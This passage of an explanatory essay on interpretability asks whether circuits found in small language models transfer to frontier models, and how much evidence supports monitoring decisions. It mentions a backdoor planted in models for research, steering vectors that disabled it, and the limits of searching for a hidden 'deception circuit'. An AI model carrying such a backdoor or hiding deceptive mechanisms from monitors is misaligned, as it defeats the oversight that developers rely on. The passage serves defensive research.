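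Patching also becomes harder to interpret, because changing one generated token can change the rest of the text, and the clean and patched runs can then no longer be compared token by token. Researchers can avoid this by giving both models the same fixed text and measuring only the next token. The models are then comparable at that point, but this does not show whether either would have written the text itself. A circuit for one step can still be a useful finding, but it does not explain how the model chose and combined the steps.

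### Faster experiments or more relevant ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper from the AI company Martian, that governments should require every developer of a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters, train on the same data, and learn to imitate the large model's outputs. They estimate the direct cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

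Upadhyay and colleagues' main evidence is about steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger in models and found a vector in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that stopped the trigger from working. The vector also worked in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after a small trained network translated it. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another group moved vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues put the computing cost of both experiments at under $80.

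These results show that some interventions transfer between models, but not that circuits do, because a steering vector can change a behaviour without revealing which heads produce it. The largest step in size in these experiments was also only eightfold, whereas the proposed analogs, with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, would stand in for models 20 to 200 times their size. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours unique to frontier models might not appear in analogs, and they list chain-of-thought reasoning among the subjects that need more study.

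An analog would still be a better proxy than most small models available today, because it would match the large model in training data and general design. However, as with transcoders, the analog could imitate the large model's outputs using a different computation.

Xu's results support the opposite position. Xu argues that every frontier model will need its own circuit analysis if the differences between model families at around 1 billion parameters persist above 70 billion. Xu did not test larger models, but the existing evidence gives little reason to assume that the differences disappear. Barez and colleagues add that finding circuits can take more computation than is practical for frontier models, so analysing each one from scratch may not be realistic.

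Small models are most useful while researchers are still working out what to look for. At the invented prices above, one experiment on the large model costs as much as a hundred on the small one. Researchers can use those hundred experiments to debug their prompts, rule out weak explanations and find tests that distinguish the remaining ones. They can then run a few well-chosen tests on the large model. Small models are much less useful for deciding whether a particular large model is safe, because that depends on the large model's own mechanisms.

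### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what someone will do with the answer.

| Evidence | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|
| Circuit found in one small model | Which hypotheses and methods to try next |
| Same head types and connections in several small models of one family | Which tests to run first in a larger model of that family |
| Predicted connections confirmed by patching in the large model | Whether to use the circuit to explain or predict the large model's behaviour on similar prompts |
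| Confirmed connections, a search for missed routes, and successful predictions on new kinds of prompt | Whether to try the circuit as one part of a monitoring system |

Even the evidence in the last row would not justify relying on the circuit as the only safeguard. The model may have a backup route that the search missed. Further training can also change which heads perform a given function, so developers would need to repeat the tests after each model update.

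Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose researchers search a small model for a circuit that hides information from users and find nothing. The large model might have learned to do this even if the small one never did. The search could also have missed the circuit in the small model, perhaps because the prompts never triggered it. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that finding no "deception circuit" among the learned features used to explain a model does not show that the model itself has none. A developer could reasonably use a failed search in the small model to decide what to test next in the large one, but not to decide against testing it.
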